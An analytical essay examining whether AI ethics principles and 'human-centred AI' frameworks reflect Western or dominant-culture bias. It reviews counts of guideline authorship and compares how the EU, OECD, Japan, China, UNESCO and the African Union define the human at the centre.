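# Whose values define human-centred AI? Dominant-culture bias in AI ethics principles

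## The five principles, human-centred AI, and what a charge of cultural bias claims

Human-centred AI is artificial intelligence designed and governed to serve human needs and values and to stay under human control. Governments, companies and international bodies define the term differently, and some say "human-centric" or "people-centred" AI instead. The term does not specify which humans are at the centre or what serving them involves. Most official texts try to clarify this with a short list of ethical principles, such as fairness, transparency and respect for autonomy. Critics argue that a few wealthy, mostly Western societies wrote these lists, which reflect their own ideas of what a person is and what makes a good life.

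A Saudi family's shared ChatGPT account illustrates what the critics mean. For *Culturally Situated AI Safety for Youth*, Alzahrani and Sharma (2026) interviewed 31 people in Saudi Arabia (eight children and teenagers, 13 parents and ten teachers) about their use of chatbots. One seven-year-old girl shared an account with her mother, brother and sister, and had asked ChatGPT how to make up with her siblings. Sharing an account saves money and lets parents see what their children ask. It also fits the way Alzahrani and Sharma describe privacy in Saudi families, where one member's disclosures reflect on everyone. As they read it, Saudi data protection law instead treats each account as having one user, an identifiable person who owns the data and consents to its use. When a girl describes a family quarrel on her mother's account, it is hard to say whose consent would count.

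Paper consent forms raise the same difficulty. *The emerging need for family-centric initiatives for obtaining consent* reports that genome researchers usually collect one signature at the start and have no means of recording what relatives think. Yet in *Clinicians' experiences of obtaining informed consent for research and treatment*, clinicians in Pakistan said that the family makes the decision, often instead of the patient.

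The details of these cases fit poorly with a clash between a Western individual and a non-Western family. Another Saudi child disliked the thought of parents reading the chat history and wanted ChatGPT to stop saving it. One of the Pakistani clinicians called the relatives who made the decisions "intruders". In Britain, *How do clinical genetics consent forms address the familial approach to confidentiality* found that many genetics services let patients choose whether their results could be used to help relatives, although national guidelines recommended a less individual approach. Letting only the patient sign also has a serious purpose, because it means nobody else can volunteer them. In *Re-imagining 'the patient'*, Weller, Lyle and Lucassen call the independent patient a Western, post-Enlightenment figure, but they trace the figure's place in medicine largely to the Nuremberg Code, whose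 drafters wanted to prevent a repeat of the medical experiments of the Second World War.

Proposals for reform therefore differ on how families should give consent. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) suggests that a DNA donor's family could decide together, while *Ethical concerns on sharing genomic data including patients' family members* asks for consent from each relative, free of pressure from those already enrolled. A consent process can also combine the two approaches. In *A primary care pharmacogenetic precision medicine pilot*, Robertson, Halliday and colleagues (2026) took written consent from each of the 148 Māori patients in a New Zealand drug-response study. They also asked each patient to name a relative or community member who could decide for them later if necessary, and made a tribal health organisation the custodian of the data.

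### Where the principles come from

The individual patient matters to AI because AI ethics took most of its vocabulary from medicine. Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, compared six prominent sets of AI principles, among them the Asilomar AI Principles, the Montreal Declaration and a code from a committee of the UK House of Lords. The six sets held 47 principles, and Floridi and Cowls could sort all of them under five headings. Four came from biomedical ethics, in the form that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had given them in a standard textbook. Floridi and Cowls added the last one:

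- Beneficence is doing good. The wording in the six sets ranges from human well-being and dignity to preserving a good environment for future generations.
- Non-maleficence is not causing harm. Privacy belongs here (five of the six sets include it), and so do security and the prevention of misuse.
- Autonomy is people's power to decide, including the power to choose which decisions to hand to a machine and to take them back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot.
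- Justice covers the sharing of AI's benefits, the avoidance of unfair discrimination and the protection of solidarity.
- Explicability combines an answer to the question of how a system works with an answer to the question of who is responsible for the way it works.

Other lists include many of the same ideas under different names. "Fairness" usually covers much of justice, and "transparency" usually means the half of explicability that concerns how a system works.

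Floridi and Cowls acknowledged that each of the six sets came from either an initiative with global scope or a Western liberal democracy, and they singled out China's perspective as particularly interesting for broadening the framework. They also warned that the documents often use similar terms to mean different things, so the convergence they found is only on headings. That is decent evidence that drafters in Montreal, London and California worry about similar matters, but no evidence either way about whether a mother in Riyadh would draw up the same list or, even if she did, mean the same thing by "privacy".

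An earlier statement of the framework appeared in *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), the product of a European forum that Floridi chaired. According to Floridi and Cowls, the European Commission's expert group on AI, of which Floridi was also a member, largely adopted the five principles. They add that the group's guidelines influenced a recommendation by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that reached 42 countries. A text can thus have few drafters and many signatories, so its number of authors depends on which group one counts.

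### Three charges under one name

A critic who calls such a list culturally biased may be making any of three claims, and it is easy to offer evidence for one as if it supported the others. All three involve a dominant culture, meaning the group whose norms a text, dataset or institution treats as the default, whether worldwide or inside one country. Authorship bias is the over-representation of some societies among the people who write principles, run studies or supply data. Content bias occurs when the wording of a principle, or the measure someone uses for it, assumes one culture's understanding of it. Effect bias occurs when applying the principle serves people outside the dominant culture worse than people within it.

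None of these claims entails another. For example, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, wrote one of the six sets of principles that Floridi and Cowls compared. It was the only one of the six drafting bodies to call for defending solidarity, including systems of mutual assistance such as social insurance. That principle does not presuppose that individuals are self-sufficient, and its European origin gives no obvious reason to expect it to work worse in Zambia than in Belgium.

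Saudi Arabia's data protection law is the reverse case, because the Saudi government issued it and it still assumes one person per account. A critic can answer that foreign authors influenced the law indirectly, since its drafters broadly followed international models, as Alzahrani and Sharma note. That may well be true, but a count of who drafted the law would not show it. The assumption is also not always harmful, since the child who did not want parents reading the chats would benefit from a rule that treated those chats as the child's own.

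Effect bias can occur even when the drafters did nothing wrong. Suppose a committee with members from every country agrees that an AI health service must be equally accurate for all its users. The service could meet that requirement and still exclude every village without smartphones or steady electricity. Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 AI experts in ten countries for *Lost in Translation*, and one of them complained that "you can't call it fair if people cannot even access it".

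Authorship bias is the easiest of these to establish, because a researcher can count authors, signatories or participants. To establish content bias, a researcher has to show that people in different places understand a term differently and that the text or measure fits only some of those understandings. Interviews can suggest this, but the answers depend a lot on how the interviewer asks. Oguine and colleagues told their participants to define each value "based on your cultural context", which invites a cultural answer. They also had only one participant from the United States and one from France, which gave them little to compare the other answers with.

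To show effect bias, researchers need to compare outcomes, such as error rates or refusals of service, for different groups under the same rule. They also need a way to distinguish the effects of culture from those of money. Hagerty and Rubinov (2019), in *Global AI Ethics*, describe a doctor in California who asked an anthropologist which beliefs kept a Mexican immigrant from bringing his HIV-positive son to the clinic regularly, but the father drove a bus for low pay and could not afford to miss work.

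### WEIRD samples, individualists and collectivists

Much of the case for content bias draws on psychology. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, objected that behavioural scientists routinely generalise about human beings from samples taken entirely from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Their review found substantial variation between populations, and they argued that Western students are often outliers. Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs (2023), in *Psychology's WEIRD Problems*, cite a count of samples in leading American journals from 2003 to 2007, which found that 68% came from the United States and about 5% from outside Europe and the English-speaking countries.

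That is authorship bias as defined above, since it concerns who supplies the data. Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs argue that correcting it would leave most of the problem unsolved. A psychologist could recruit participants in every country and still look for explanations only inside the individual, give them tasks modelled on school tests, and depend on Western institutions for funding and publication. Similarly, the organisers of an AI ethics panel might recruit members from every continent and then give them a questionnaire about individual consent.

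Critics most often have in mind the difference between individualist cultures, in which people see the self as independent, and collectivist cultures, in which they see it as interdependent with others. Schmer-Galunder (2026) argues in *Culture in the Code* that AI developers build the individualist view into their datasets. These represent a person as a bounded, autonomous self and a community as a collection of such selves, whereas most societies in history have understood people through their relationships. Relational ethics shares that understanding, and reasons from relationships and communities instead of separate individuals.

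Lawmakers have sometimes written the collectivist view into rules. *China*, a study of how the country regulates genomic data, describes measures that required consent from both research participants and their family members, and attributes this requirement to a collectivist philosophy. The drafters did not specify which family members had to consent, so researchers could not be sure how to comply.

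The contrast is rough and predicts less than one might hope. Kahn, Pere and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy*, asked 32 villagers in Togo about privacy after the government had used phone records and machine learning to choose who would receive cash aid. The villagers wanted to keep sensitive information from members of their own households, in-laws and neighbours. This is roughly the opposite of what we would expect if people in collectivist societies treat information as the family's. Fourteen said that disclosure, especially about their finances, could bring shame, nine feared jealousy, and six feared losing some of their autonomy. One woman who had been unable to feed her family for three days had told only her brother-in-law. Seven villagers remarked, without prompting, that they had no such concern about a distant body like the government having the same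 information.

Many of the villagers at first thought the interviewers were part of the aid programme, which may be one reason they talked so much about money. Kahn and colleagues doubt that this misunderstanding changed the overall pattern. If they are right, these villagers do think about privacy in terms of relationships, as the collectivist label suggests, but they want protection from some of those relationships.

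Nationality is a poor proxy for culture. Hagerty and Rubinov criticise what the anthropologist Arthur Kleinman called the "trait list" approach, in which the Chinese believe one thing and Americans another, and point out that Vladimir Putin, Garry Kasparov and Maria Sharapova are all Russian. Averaging survey answers by country hides differences among people of the same nationality, including those between a national majority and the minorities who live under its norms. The term WEIRD has a related weakness. The glossary of FORRT, an organisation that promotes open research, records the objection that the term divides the world in two and erases variation between and within societies.

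Broader labels leave out even more detail. Evani Radiya-Dixit and Angèle Christin interviewed 20 scholars and practitioners for *Moving Beyond the Term "Global South" in AI Ethics and Policy* (2025), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. They found that "Global South", which often covers more than 70 countries, tends to imply that those countries are all alike, underdeveloped and technologically illiterate. Many in the field felt pressure to use the term anyway, because research money and prestige centre on the United States. Radiya-Dixit and Christin don't propose a replacement, since another broad term might carry the same stereotypes. They want writers to name the region and the power structure they mean.

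The term "Western" deserves the same suspicion, as the British dispute over genetics forms suggests. The boundary between Western and non-Western is also unclear. When Kahn and colleagues showed a draft of their paper to a village leader in Togo, the leader replied that Europeans had influenced the African perspective through the school system.

### Different values and universal values

Interviews and surveys can support the factual claim that people hold different values. Moral relativism is a philosophical thesis, roughly that right and wrong depend on a society's standards, so no value holds for everyone. Hagerty and Rubinov accept the factual claim but do not endorse relativism. They write that words like "fairness" and "privacy" can mean different things in different places, but that some societies' ethical systems have caused profound suffering and not all systems are equal.

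The thesis does not follow from the fact, because people can share a value and disagree about what it requires. Kahn and colleagues compared the Togolese villagers with privacy specialists, and both groups wanted helpful uses of phone data and feared harmful ones. The specialists were thinking of surveillance by states and companies, while the villagers were thinking of gossip and envy among neighbours. Both groups may be right about the danger closest to them. A universalist can therefore fully accept the charge of content bias and still say that privacy matters to everyone and that the Saudi law expresses that value badly.

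The critics would also have trouble relying on relativism. One expert whom Oguine and colleagues interviewed compared applying one's own ethics to an unfamiliar culture with colonisation. This moral objection to what outsiders do has force only if outsiders, too, have reason to respect other people's say over their own lives. If every standard were local, a company could reply that its own society's standards permit what it is doing. The relativist might fairly answer that such societies profess equality and fail to meet their own standards, but this works only against societies that profess equality.

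Relativists also have to say whose standards count as a society's own. Hagerty and Rubinov describe a Saudi government app that texted male relatives about women's movements, when a woman needed a male guardian's signed consent to travel abroad. The app fitted the official norms exactly. The journalist Safa Alahmad, one of the women it tracked, called the text service "a vicious reminder that Big Brother is watching me", and other women protested on Twitter. Whether the app suited Saudi culture depends on whether the guardians' or the women's standards count, and a survey of national values can't settle that.

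## Who wrote the world's AI ethics guidelines

Most claims about who wrote the world's AI ethics guidelines rest on a few reviews, in which researchers collect all the guidelines they can find and count them by country. Nobody keeps an official register of these documents. Organisations post them on their own websites, and academic databases do not index them. The totals therefore depend a good deal on where the reviewers looked and what they counted as a guideline.

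### How a guideline review works

For their review *Artificial Intelligence*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 AI ethics documents. They found 27 through four web pages that listed such documents. They then searched Google for six phrases, such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", and checked up to 200 results for each, which added 28. References in those documents led to 17 more, and they found another 12 before they stopped looking on 23 April 2019. A document qualified if an institution had issued it, its title or description referred to AI, and it expressed a moral preference for some course of action. It also had to be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek.

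One researcher then coded the documents, labelling passages so that differently worded texts could be compared. Of the 3,457 labels, 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers grouped these under 11 broader principles. For example, they put "explainability" and "disclosure" under transparency, and "consent" and "empowerment" under freedom and autonomy.

Jobin and colleagues reviewed 84 documents, of which 20 came from the United States, 19 from EU institutions and member states (not counting the UK), 14 from the United Kingdom and four from Japan. India, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates had one each, and no African or South American country had any. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Freedom and autonomy appeared in 34 and solidarity in only six. No principle appeared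 in all 84. Jobin and colleagues saw convergence on the five most common principles, but warned that the documents differed on what the principles meant, why they mattered and how to put them into practice.

### Larger and more recent counts

Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2024), in *Worldwide AI Ethics*, more than doubled the sample, to 200 documents. They worked mostly from Brazil and also searched in Spanish and Portuguese, but the imbalance remained. North America produced 34.5% of the documents, Western Europe 31.5% and East Asia 11.5%, while South America, Africa and Oceania together produced less than 4.5%. The US share was 29%, compared with 24% in the earlier review.

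Nearly two thirds of those 200 documents date from 2017 to 2019, so the data is getting old. A search found no similar count from 2025 or 2026. The closest substitute is *Governance Gaps* (2025), by the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank. It counts 734 AI policy instruments issued up to the end of 2024, including government programmes, national strategies and a few laws as well as ethics guidelines. Europe and Central Asia account for 299, North America for 147, Latin America and the Caribbean for 45, and sub-Saharan Africa for 15. The Global South's share is about a quarter overall, but it rose from 20% in 2017 to 38% in 2024.

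The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) also suggests that the balance is shifting. It tracks which responsible-AI topics each country's national frameworks cover. Countries in the Global South account for 203 of the 306 cases in which a country has newly covered a topic since the index's first edition, though this is partly because the Global South has far more countries than the North. Their commitments are also weaker on paper, with 78% of cases non-binding, compared with 42% in the North.

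Authorship bias is well established for the ethics guidelines of the late 2010s, which include most of the famous ones. It seems to be shrinking in government policy, although authorship there was very uneven to begin with.

### Documents the searches missed

Some of the imbalance comes from how the researchers searched. Jobin and colleagues list no document from China, whereas Corrêa and colleagues found 11. At least one of those, a framework from the technology company Tencent, dates from 2018, so it existed when Jobin and colleagues searched. They acknowledged that their results might lean towards English. But language explains only part of the gap, since adding Spanish and Portuguese raised the Latin American total from zero to only seven.

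The Igarapé Institute's records give a better idea of the size of the problem, because they list the source of each document. The institute took some documents from older lists and found others by searching for the names of countries and regions together with phrases such as "AI policy". By its figures, roughly 38% of the documents from its own searches came from the Global South. The share was under 10% both for documents from Jobin and colleagues' list and for those from an inventory kept by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch. The institute's searches also covered later years, when the South was publishing more, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that the older lists missed many documents from the South.

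Later reviewers inherit these omissions. Corrêa and colleagues used AlgorithmWatch's inventory of 167 documents as one of their two main sources, although it had none from Latin America and only two from southern Africa and southern Asia. Their result, like that of Jobin and colleagues, therefore depends partly on what the older lists left out.

Inclusion rules can also skew a sample. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) covers 13 documents from "major supranational bodies". Eight come from the EU, which began issuing such texts relatively early, so a count of the principles in this sample would mostly reflect the EU's.

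China published 102,161 AI research papers in 2019 and the United States 74,386, yet China supplied only 5.5% of the guidelines and India 0.5%. Corrêa and colleagues think it would be wrong to conclude that people in countries that supplied few guidelines are ignoring AI ethics. The debate may be going on in other languages, or in forms that a search for guidelines doesn't catch, such as the data protection laws that 17 of the African Union's 55 members had passed. This is a fair point about who is thinking about AI ethics, but a weaker answer to the charge of authorship bias, because a debate that foreign researchers cannot find is unlikely to have much influence on international principles.

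### A leaflet and a treaty each count once

These reviews give every document the same weight. In Jobin and colleagues' list, the "Commitments and principles" of OP, a Finnish financial group, count as much as a joint statement by G7 leaders. Nine of the 20 American documents came from four organisations: three from the AI Now Institute, a research centre, and two each from Microsoft, Intel and IBM. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, which 37 countries had signed by November 2024, is likewise one entry among the Igarapé Institute's 734.

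Weighting the documents differently would change the ranking. Companies and non-profit organisations issued 42 of the 69 North American documents in Corrêa and colleagues' sample, and governments only 12. North America accounts for about a third of all the documents but only about a quarter of those issued by governments. The lower figure is the better measure for critics who care about rules with public authority, though those who think that Google and Microsoft shape AI more than most ministries do might reasonably prefer the higher one.

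The reviews also count the organisations that issued the guidelines, which may not have written them. About two thirds of the documents in *Worldwide AI Ethics* name no author, so the country recorded is that of the issuing organisation. In Jobin and colleagues' sample, 24 of the 84 documents were addressed only to people within the issuer's own sphere, such as its staff or members. A Finnish company that tells its employees how to use AI is not imposing Finnish values on other countries. The complaint about dominant cultures has more force against guidelines presented as universal, which the reviews do not count separately.

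### From authorship to content

*Ethics Without Teeth?* (2026), a review of 54 national and international AI declarations, adds up the shares of the United States, the United Kingdom and other Western countries in Jobin and colleagues' sample. It gets a total of 67% and infers that Western values significantly influence AI ethics principles. That may be true, but the 67% describes where the issuers are based, and even a perfect count of issuers would not show what they wrote.

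Roche, Wall and Lewis (2022), in *Ethics and diversity in artificial intelligence policies, strategies and initiatives*, used software to search 463 AI documents from a list kept by the Council of Europe for 11 groups of terms, including "Global South", "developing countries", "Africa" and "sustainable". A third of the documents contained none of these terms. The "sustainable" group was the most common, appearing in 49% of the documents, while the "Global South" group appeared in 5.4%. Roche and colleagues conclude that voices from the Global South are largely absent.

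The method only detects listed terms, so a company's promise of "sustainable growth" would count as a match, while a Kenyan guideline that discussed Kenya but never used the word "Africa" might not. Even with such a broad list, a third of the documents had no match. This is decent evidence that many drafters weren't thinking about poorer countries, but it doesn't show that their principles would fit those countries badly.

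Corrêa and colleagues found that the most common principles differed little between regions. The top five were the same in North America and Europe. In Asia, beneficence and non-maleficence (which they treat as one principle) came fifth with 74%, and accountability fell to sixth with 70%. We might expect larger differences if Western authorship had given the principles Western content.

*Ethics Without Teeth?* reports larger differences. More than 75% of the African declarations listed autonomy, compared with 38% of those from the Americas and 13% of the European ones, although critics often treat autonomy as the most Western of the principles. This is weak evidence, because one person did all the coding and the regional groups look very small. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of an eighth, so 13% may represent a single document. European governments may also have left autonomy to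 EU texts, which the review counts separately. Still, the result does not support the idea that African governments would not have listed autonomy for themselves.

The review's summary is also easy to misread. It reports 100% "universal adoption" of privacy because the review classed privacy as a dominant principle in all four regions, even though only half of the European declarations listed it.

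### What the coding can hide

The way researchers code the documents may make them look more alike than they are. Corrêa and colleagues began with a list of principles drawn from earlier reviews and added a new one only if it appeared more than ten times. South America, Africa and Oceania together supplied fewer than nine documents, so a new principle that appeared in all of them and nowhere else would not have been added. The Igarapé Institute sorted its documents under five headings adapted from the OECD's principles. Its finding that 450 of them support "human-centered values and fairness" shows that they fit one of these headings, which is fairly easy to do.

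Indonesia is an example of what such headings can leave out. *Ethics Without Teeth?* reports that the country bases its approach to AI ethics on Pancasila, the national philosophy, which includes belief in one God and democratic consultation. A reviewer could file consultation under democratic values, but belief in God would have no obvious place in any of these schemes.

The number of principles also depends on who groups them. Floridi and Cowls arrived at five, Jobin and colleagues at 11 and Corrêa and colleagues at 17. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025), which compares several such reviews, lists one by Zeng and colleagues that found ten principles in 27 documents, including "humanity", "collaboration" and "share". Broad headings make agreement easier to find. Corrêa and colleagues put autonomy and "technological sovereignty" under one heading, so a person's right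 to make their own decisions and a government's wish to be independent of foreign technology count as the same principle.

Reviewers who compare the guidelines' wording find plenty of disagreement, but it often doesn't divide Western from non-Western documents. Corrêa and colleagues compare two accounts of transparency. Tencent's framework calls for audits and for protecting "individuals' right to know". A guide from the consultancy PwC says people should be able to look "under the hood" and calls for explanations suited to different audiences, but it doesn't mention audits or a right to know. The Chinese company's text is therefore the more individualist of the two on transparency, at least on paper.

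Human-centredness varies in the same way. One text in the sample asks for technology that benefits "the people" and is built from their data by methods they have chosen. IBM's guide tells designers to follow the norms and values of "your user group", which could be a small set of customers. Corrêa and colleagues found that documents often used the principle as a catch-all for other things people value, such as freedom or privacy.

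Jobin and colleagues found similar splits in a mostly Western sample. Data protection offices and non-profits tended to propose audits to achieve transparency, while companies preferred technical solutions. The stated beneficiaries of AI ranged from customers in some documents to "everyone" or even "all sentient creatures" in others. These differences seem to reflect what an organisation does more than its culture. They weaken the claim that the guidelines express a single Western view, though organisations that disagree about audits can still share assumptions about what a person is.

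Countries disagree on some points, but "Western" and "non-Western" are poor labels for these disagreements. Corrêa and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of two 2018 documents, a Chinese white paper on AI standards and India's national strategy paper. They read the Chinese paper as accepting that AI may gather more information than people have agreed to give, and the Indian paper as aiming for the public to understand enough to give meaningful consent. A reviewer who recorded only that both documents come from Asia and discuss privacy would miss this difference.

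*Ethics Without Teeth?* notes that the principles in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mirrored the OECD's. It treats AI declarations as a family of texts in which later ones adopt parts of a common package and vary the rest. None of these reviews measures how much of one document comes from another, so agreement between countries could mean that drafters reached similar views separately or that they started from the same well-known text. Governments may have good reasons to borrow, such as making trade easier or saving scarce staff time, and they may sincerely endorse what they copy. But if they are copying, a rise in guidelines from the Global South would be weak evidence that the content of guidelines had changed.

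## What governments and international bodies mean by human-centred AI

Governments that promise human-centred AI rarely define it in detail. Readers have to infer its meaning by looking at whom each text protects, what it protects them from, who makes the decisions, and whether communities or the natural world have claims of their own. The official texts differ on all of these points, even though a count of principles would put most of the texts under the same headings.

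Two of the texts are European. The first is *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group largely adopted the five principles of Floridi and Cowls, and received more than 500 comments on a draft it released in December 2018. The second text, the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), builds on those guidelines and is unusual in being binding law. Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators around the world have mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations.

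The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is voluntary. More than 50 experts did preparatory work for it in four meetings, and member governments revised it in 2023 and 2024. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions endorse its principles. Leaders of the G20, which includes China, India and Saudi Arabia, welcomed principles drawn from it in June 2019. Japan's Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI wrote the country's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, which another government council adopted in 2019. Maruyama, in *Analyzing the Discussion Process Leading to the Decision*, used the minutes of eight sessions that the drafters held in 2018.

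President Xi Jinping announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Within a week, China's UN ambassador asked for it to go to the General Assembly (Zhang, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). China added a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) has the widest formal backing, since the organisation's 193 member states adopted it. The African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024) comes from a region that was almost entirely absent from early counts of guidelines.

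| Text | The human | Main dangers | Who decides | Community and nature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-Level Expert Group on AI (2019) and European Union (2024) | An individual with dignity and legal rights | Manipulation, social scoring, discrimination, unsafe products | EU lawmakers and regulators, with people overseeing AI systems | The environment is a protected public interest, and cultural diversity is an aim |
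| OECD (2019, revised 2024) | An individual in a democracy | Unfair treatment, loss of privacy, disinformation, unsafe systems | Governments and the organisations that build or run AI | The environment counts, but communities hardly appear |
| Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI (2019) | People as members of a society | Over-dependence on AI, manipulation, new social divisions | Individuals in their own use of AI; government, industry, universities and the public on rules | Sustainability is one of three basic values |
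| UNESCO (2021) | Human beings and human communities | Harm, subordination, mass surveillance, social scoring | Member states, with broad public participation | Both have standing, and flourishing ecosystems are a core value |
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023) and the action plan (2025) | Humanity, divided into sovereign countries | Foreign interference, terrorism and crime, loss of human control, technological monopolies | States, by consensus and within the UN | Social order matters; climate and biodiversity are problems that AI can help with |
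| African Union (2024) | Africans, both as people and as a continent | Bias, exclusion, dependence on foreign technology | African governments, with local needs first | Culture and indigenous knowledge matter; nature is mainly part of development |

### Individuals, societies and states

The European texts focus most clearly on the individual. The expert group's glossary ties human-centred AI to dignity and to the "unique and inalienable moral status" of the human being. The AI Act bans practices that bypass a person's judgement, such as subliminal manipulation. It also bans social scoring, in which a person's behaviour in one part of life leads to worse treatment in an unrelated part.

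The Act's drafters wrote of a "European human-centric approach" and "Union values", and did not present this person as universal. Their language is more modest than that of many ethics guidelines. The law still applies to foreign companies that intend their systems' output for use in the EU. A developer in Nairobi with customers in Lisbon has to follow European rules when serving them, but its Kenyan customers gain no rights from those rules.

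The Act does not cover AI for military, defence or national security purposes. The drafters excluded it because national security is the responsibility of each member state and because they thought public international law a better framework for the use of lethal force. The Act therefore does not protect people from AI that a European army uses to choose targets. China's Initiative, by contrast, contains a sentence urging a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI. A 2026 report by the UN human rights office on states' duties also covers military uses, according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*.

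The EU and the OECD also had commercial reasons for using the phrase. The European Commission's *Article 1*, a web page with the Act's opening article, lists improving the EU's internal market as the first purpose and promoting the uptake of human-centric AI as the second. The European Union (2026) repeated both aims in another AI regulation. The OECD's members hoped to turn trustworthiness into "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". Commercial and human-centred goals are compatible, since people are more likely to buy products they trust, but this approach treats people partly as customers.

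The OECD's wording has also become more individualist. An older version, published with a short rationale, lists "freedom, dignity and autonomy" among the values to respect, where the current version has "autonomy of individuals". A critic could call this content bias, because the new wording excludes the autonomy of a family or a people. But the same document also uses "autonomy" for the capacities of AI systems, so the drafters may only have been clarifying that they meant people. The OECD's summary of the 2024 revision doesn't mention the change.

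The Japanese drafters started from society, describing each of their three basic values (dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability) as a feature of a society, such as "a society that has respect for human dignity". They hoped AI would help with problems such as Japan's ageing population, labour shortages and rural depopulation. They also gave unusual prominence to the worry that people would become over-dependent on AI.

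This text gives individuals a good deal of power, though it could easily be labelled collectivist. It says people must decide for themselves how to use AI, and the drafters wanted them to have a real role in managing their personal data. The text is more notable for how much the drafters expected of everyone. In their "AI-ready society", all citizens have learned the basics of AI and companies have built their strategies around it. At times it is hard to tell whether AI is serving people or people are preparing themselves for AI. The drafters answered that humans must still decide what they are using AI for.

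China's Initiative promises a "people-centered approach", but by "people" it mostly means humanity as a whole. It does not use the terms "human rights" or "dignity". The equal rights it refers to are those of countries, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", to develop and use AI. One condition of the people-centred approach is "social security", which here seems to mean a safe and orderly society rather than pensions.

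Comparing the Initiative with the Act is slightly unfair, because the Act is a law and the Initiative is a statement of foreign policy, and diplomats write mainly about states. The Initiative also covers personal privacy, non-discrimination and human control of AI, and lists democracy and freedom among humanity's common values. Even so, it could just as easily have mentioned human rights, as the OECD's text does, but it emphasises sovereignty instead. The 2025 action plan kept that emphasis and added more on energy-efficient computing and preserving the diversity of human civilisation.

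UNESCO came closest to treating communities as more than groups of individuals. Its text protects any "human being or human community" from harm or subordination, and one of its core values is life in peaceful, just and interconnected societies. The United States was not a member of UNESCO in 2021, so it had no vote on the wording.

The African Union's strategy is centred on Africa at least as much as on humans in general. African governments wrote it around development and local needs, and they seem to have feared Africans being left without AI as much as being harmed by it. The fear of being left without AI is hard to express in the European vocabulary of protection, because a person without electricity or a phone needs access to a system before anyone can oversee it.

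These texts usually describe nature as something people need. The OECD's members added an explicit reference to environmental sustainability in 2024, and UNESCO's members went further by making flourishing ecosystems a value in their own right. None of the texts gives animals or forests a claim that would clearly override a human interest.

### Two agreements from 2026

India organised the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 around "people, planet and progress", with a Sanskrit motto that means welfare and happiness for all. The United States and China both endorsed the summit's declaration, which is voluntary and deals mostly with access to AI and its benefits. A motto about everyone's welfare is easy to endorse, partly because it leaves open whether a government may restrict some people's freedom in pursuit of that welfare.

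The Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 elected states, took a more legal approach. On 6 October 2026 it adopted Resolution 63/15, its first detailed resolution on AI alone. Yuval Shany, a law professor, summarises the resolution in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*. The resolution's co-sponsors, thirteen states from four UN regions, put "human dignity and human agency" at the centre of AI and relied on existing human rights treaties, so "human" again means a person with individual rights.

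The resolution lists dangers that the OECD does not, including the effects of AI on cultural diversity and on "low-resources languages", meaning those with little digital text for an AI system to learn from. It also calls for technology transfer and for developing countries to participate fully in discussions of AI.

Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways. A month before its adoption, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had called for common safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). The council adopted the resolution without a vote, which means that no member insisted on one but doesn't show how strongly members supported it.

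### Who has counted as human

Some critics object to the word "human" itself. Colonial governments and slave owners often spoke of the rights of man while denying those rights to most of the people under their power. Taylor, O'Dell and Murphy (2023), in *Human-centric AI*, report that this history raises the question of whose values count when someone promises to put humans at the centre. They add that AI has always been human-centred, because people choose its data and its goals. If they are right, a government that makes this promise commits itself to little until it specifies which humans it means.

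In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac argued more broadly that colonial patterns of power persist in AI. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Png at the University of Oxford. Their main concept is coloniality, the survival of these patterns after colonies became independent. They saw it in the low pay of data labellers in poorer countries, and in the way Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, tested its tools in Nigerian and Kenyan elections, where data protection was weaker. They also saw it in AI governance, because the countries with the most power over the technology were writing rules for everyone.

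Mohamed, Png and Isaac wanted researchers to examine their own assumptions and to learn from the communities they work with, instead of only teaching them. They also wanted those communities to organise and set their own aims for the technology. They did not propose discarding existing AI ethics.

The pattern can occur inside a single rich country. Taylor and colleagues describe an American algorithm that used the cost of patients' past care to predict how ill they were. Black patients had less access to care, and many distrusted doctors because of a long history of unethical experiments. Their care had therefore cost less, and the algorithm rated them as healthier than they were. The developers may well have wanted to serve every patient, but their measure of need suited patients who could easily get treatment.

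The argument is weaker as a criticism of the wording of current official texts, whose drafters evidently know about the people earlier declarations left out. The AI Act lists people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities among those most vulnerable to exploitation, and Resolution 63/15 covers victims of racism.

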